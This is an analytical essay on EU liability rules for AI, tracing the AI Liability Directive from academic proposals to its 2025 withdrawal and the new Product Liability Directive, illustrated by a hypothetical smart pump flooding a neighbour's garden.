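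Lohsse and colleagues use a farm pump to illustrate how AI spreads through an economy. Farmers once drove their pumps with human or animal muscle, then connected them to the electricity grid, and now connect them to the cloud. A "smart" pump uses sensors in the field to determine which plants need water, how much and when, and its water is bought when the price is lowest. They expected practically every product to develop in the same way.

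They did not describe an accident, but suppose the pump runs all night and floods the garden next door. The farmer has a contract with the seller, and perhaps others with a cloud provider and a water company. The neighbour has no contract with any of them and so cannot rely on sales law.

### Three kinds of claim

The neighbour might have up to three claims, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022): one based on fault, one under a national strict liability rule, and one against the producer. The usual justification for strict liability is that a person who benefits from exposing the public to a risk should pay if that risk causes harm.

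| Claim | Against whom | What the neighbour must prove | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability under national law | Anyone who acted wrongly, such as a farmer who ignored a warning | Damage, fault and the causal link | Fails if nobody was at fault |
| Strict liability under national law | Usually the owner or operator | That a risk covered by the rule caused the damage | Each country chooses the risks |
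| Product Liability Directive of 1985 | The producer or importer, and in some cases the seller | Damage, a defect and the causal link | Only private individuals; for property, only consumer goods and damage above €500 |

National strict liability rules vary widely. French law has a general rule for harm caused by objects, whereas German law lists particular dangers, such as cars and aircraft. The neighbour's occupation also matters, because the owner of a flooded commercial nursery cannot use the 1985 directive to recover the value of the plants.

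### The argument of 2019

Lohsse and colleagues began with the difficulty of finding out what went wrong. A system that learns may do things that nobody could have predicted, and in the Internet of Things, where connected devices exchange data, many companies contribute to a single result. The pump may have flooded the garden because of a broken sensor, a wrong weather forecast, a bad software update or a watering schedule it had learned by itself. They thought it might be impossible to establish the cause in such cases.

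They wanted legal certainty because businesses need to know their liability risks before they can invest and buy insurance, and because users will accept AI only if victims get fair and fast compensation. There is some evidence for the first reason in a 2020 survey cited in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text of the AI Liability Directive. Among companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. The survey doesn't show that a new law would have led them to adopt it.

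The authors also preferred EU rules to national ones. They argued that different national laws on products such as Amazon's Echo Dot loudspeaker, the best-selling product on Amazon.com over the previous Christmas season, would hinder cross-border trade. They thought a worldwide treaty would be better still, but unrealistic while China and the United States were competing for leadership in AI.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because national tort laws already differ for every other product. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, later raised the same objection, asking why fragmentation justified a law for AI alone. The Commission replied that AI was especially important for the internal market, but that does not show that differences between tort laws hinder trade in AI more than trade in other products.

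Lohsse and colleagues first considered whether the producer should pay. The 1985 directive defined products as "movables", so it was unclear whether it covered software. They argued that even an updated directive would not be enough, because many risks depend on how people use AI and can hardly be traced to a defect. A pump may work as designed and still flood the neighbour's garden because the farmer runs it on a slope above.

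They therefore saw good grounds for making the operator liable as well. They found it "highly doubtful" that liability should be excluded because an operator cannot predict what a self-learning system will do, since the operator creates the additional risk by continuing to run the system and benefits from doing so. Their answer relies on the operator's benefit and doesn't solve the problem of control. If the farmer can't influence the pump's decisions, making the farmer pay may reduce use of the pump but won't make its software safer. The manufacturer can change the software, which is an argument for concentrating liability there.

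The authors had their own doubts about strict liability, which could discourage companies from selling smart products and customers from buying them. A general rule would adapt to new technology but might cover every use of AI in a smartphone, while separate rules for each sector would be more predictable but would always lag behind the technology. Legislators would also have to decide whether an operator who had installed every update could escape liability, whether to cap claims, and how to make the risks insurable. The EU had little experience with strict liability because it had mostly left it to the member states.

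Lohsse and colleagues concluded that "completely new concepts" were probably unnecessary. They recommended combining existing ones, such as fault, strict liability, product liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds, with adjustments for each sector. They support operator liability more strongly in some passages than in others, perhaps because three people wrote the text. Like their other introductions, this one states only their personal opinions. One footnote cites Staudenmayer's co-written 1999 book on European integration for a remark on the political weight of European Council conclusions.

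### From Münster to the Commission's drafting table

Staudenmayer opened the fourth colloquium on 12 April 2018 with a talk on EU-level discussions about liability for AI, robots and the Internet of Things, according to the University of Münster's *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (2018). The panel he moderated was to include Mady Delvaux-Stehres, a member of the European Parliament, which had called for legislation on robotics in 2017. Less than two weeks after the colloquium, the Commission published a policy paper on AI and a staff document on liability for new technologies.

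The Commission had also set up an expert group with two branches. One examined whether the Product Liability Directive still worked. The other, on new technologies, looked at liability as a whole, including owners, operators and insurers, and published its report in November 2019. The Commission then paid for further research, including a comparison of national tort laws by Ernst Karner, Bernhard Koch and Mark Geistfeld. Karner and Koch had both spoken at the 2018 Münster colloquium.

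In October 2020 Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. On 25 October 2021, Staudenmayer spoke in Prague at a conference on self-driving cars, according to the Institute of State and Law's *Autonomous Vehicles and AI* (2021). He discussed the Commission's ongoing work on AI liability, on which it had opened a public consultation a week earlier. The Institute wrote in the abstract that he "is involved in drafting European legislation on AI liability".

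The most direct evidence of a personal role in the proposal comes from the conference organisers, and it does not show which parts he worked on or what he wanted them to contain. The European Commission names his department, DG Justice and Consumers, as the lead for the AI Liability Directive. Representatives of 13 Commission departments and services, including the Legal Service, attended the February 2022 meeting on the directive's impact assessment.

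### Two aids to proof

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive together with a new Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have left the meaning of fault and damage to national law. It addressed only the difficulty of proving a fault-based claim, using two tools.

The first, disclosure, allowed a court to order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to hand over relevant evidence if the victim had presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. The order could cover only what was necessary and proportionate, and the court had to protect trade secrets. If the defendant refused to comply, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

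An ordinary irrigation pump would probably not have been high-risk, so the neighbour could not have used this tool. But the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, treats similar software as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in a town's water supply. If such a system had caused the flood, a resident could have asked the court for its records, which might show whether the provider had tested it properly or the water company had ignored an alarm.

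The second tool, a rebuttable presumption of causation, could help victims of any type of AI system, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022). The court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system to act as it did, or to fail to act as it should have, unless the defendant disproved this.

Suppose the farmer knew that a moisture sensor was broken but left the pump running. The neighbour would have to prove that this breached a duty meant to prevent such damage, and that the pump, not heavy rain, had flooded the garden. If it was also reasonably likely that the broken sensor had influenced the pump, the court could presume that it had, without the neighbour having to explain how the software used the sensor's readings. For a system that was not high-risk, however, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for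 the victim to prove the link.

The farmer could rebut the presumption, for example with records showing that the pump had acted on a faulty instruction from the manufacturer's server instead of the sensor's reading. The neighbour would then need a claim against the manufacturer. If the pump had learned a bad watering schedule and nobody had been careless, the directive would not have helped the neighbour.

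In Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, Mindy Duffourc points out that fault-based liability requires fault, and that the proposed directive did nothing to define fault in cases involving AI. She regards this as the proposal's basic weakness. Her example is a medical system so hard to interpret that it is unclear who, if anyone, did something wrong.

### Strict liability postponed

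The proposal followed the 2019 introduction in seeking legal certainty through EU rules and in adjusting traditional fault-based liability instead of replacing it. But Lohsse and colleagues had recommended different combinations for different sectors, whereas the proposal applied the same proof rules to AI in most fields. It also left out strict liability for operators, which they had considered, in at least some of their reasoning, a necessary addition to product liability. The Commission would review the need for strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the deadline for writing the directive into national law.

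The European Commission had three reasons for waiting on strict liability. The AI systems for which it might be appropriate were mostly not yet on the market, businesses strongly opposed it, and the Commission had to consider what was politically feasible. The first reason is the most defensible, but it would also have been a reason to delay rules on problems of proof. The Commission proposed those rules even though it admitted that no court cases had yet raised such problems.

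The Commission had compared three options: the proof rules alone, the proof rules with strict liability, and the proof rules with a later review of whether to add strict liability. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board objected that the first and third appeared identical in substance, since the Commission could review any law once it had more evidence. In its revised assessment, the Commission gave both the same scores but kept the third, explaining that a built-in review took account of Parliament's request.

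Seven weeks after the Commission published the proposals, Staudenmayer presented its work on AI liability at the start of the seventh colloquium. The University of Münster's *Liability for AI* (2022) advertised the event as the first expert discussion of the two texts. A good deal of the programme covered alternatives. Georg Borges spoke on operator liability, Christiane Wendehorst compared it with product liability, and Gerald Spindler discussed the advantages and disadvantages of different approaches.

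The editors, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, again wrote a joint introduction to the colloquium volume, *Liability for AI* (2023). Its title describes liability for AI as "a new chapter of adapting European private law to the digital transition", and its headings include "Holistic approach" and "Targeted approach", terms the European Commission had used to justify its proposals. The Commission had also described the directive as adapting private law to "the needs of the transition to the digital economy". The similar wording is consistent with Staudenmayer's involvement in the drafting, but such phrases are too common in Brussels to identify an author.

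Two contributors to the same book criticise the proposals. Frederico Oliveira da Silva of the consumer organisation BEUC called his chapter "EU AI liability proposal: An obstacle course for consumers", and parts of it discuss the fault requirement and the two aids to proof. The flooded neighbour's case supports that description, because the presumption covers one link in the chain and the neighbour must prove most of the others before it applies. Helmut Heiss of Zurich wrote about insurance, and said in a heading that in the product liability proposal the "Commission avoids the issue of compulsory insurance".

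The European Commission considered shifting the whole burden of proof to the defendant but decided against it because higher liability risks might hamper innovation and slow the adoption of AI. It chose rebuttable presumptions instead, as the "least interventionist tool". Its public consultation had drawn 233 responses. Consumer organisations, academic institutions and individual citizens strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses considered it disproportionate. The Commission called the result a balance, but it sided with business on strict liability, at least until the review.

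### Withdrawal, and a new Product Liability Directive

The full Parliament never voted on the AI Liability Directive. Work on it stopped until the EU adopted the AI Act, and in July 2024 the Commission sent an updated version that matched the act's wording, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. A study for Parliament that September recommended a broader regulation on software liability and discussed combining fault-based and strict liability.

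In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May, although the legal affairs committee had been planning votes for early 2026. The withdrawal became official in October 2025. Staudenmayer had moved to another unit almost two years before the announcement, and Parliament's history of the file contains no comment from him.

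Duffourc was not surprised by the decision. She thinks national courts, working from their own legal traditions, may achieve more than EU legislation on fault, which is the opposite of what Lohsse and colleagues argued in 2019. Her approach avoids forcing one set of proof rules on very different legal systems, but a victim has to bring a long and expensive case before the law becomes clearer.

The EU adopted the new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. DG GROW, the Commission department for industry and the internal market, led that proposal, so it belongs less directly to Staudenmayer's record than the directive that failed. The new directive settles the old question about "movables" by treating software as a product. Victims can also claim compensation when a software update, AI or a digital service needed to operate a product makes it unsafe, according to EUbusiness, a news site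 on EU affairs. Manufacturers may have to disclose evidence, and courts can ease the burden of proof in complex cases.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If the farmer's pump is covered, the neighbour can sue the manufacturer over defective software without proving carelessness, and the €500 threshold no longer applies. If the pump is older, the 1985 directive still governs the claim. A nursery next door can't recover the value of its plants under either directive, and a claim against the farmer depends entirely on national law.
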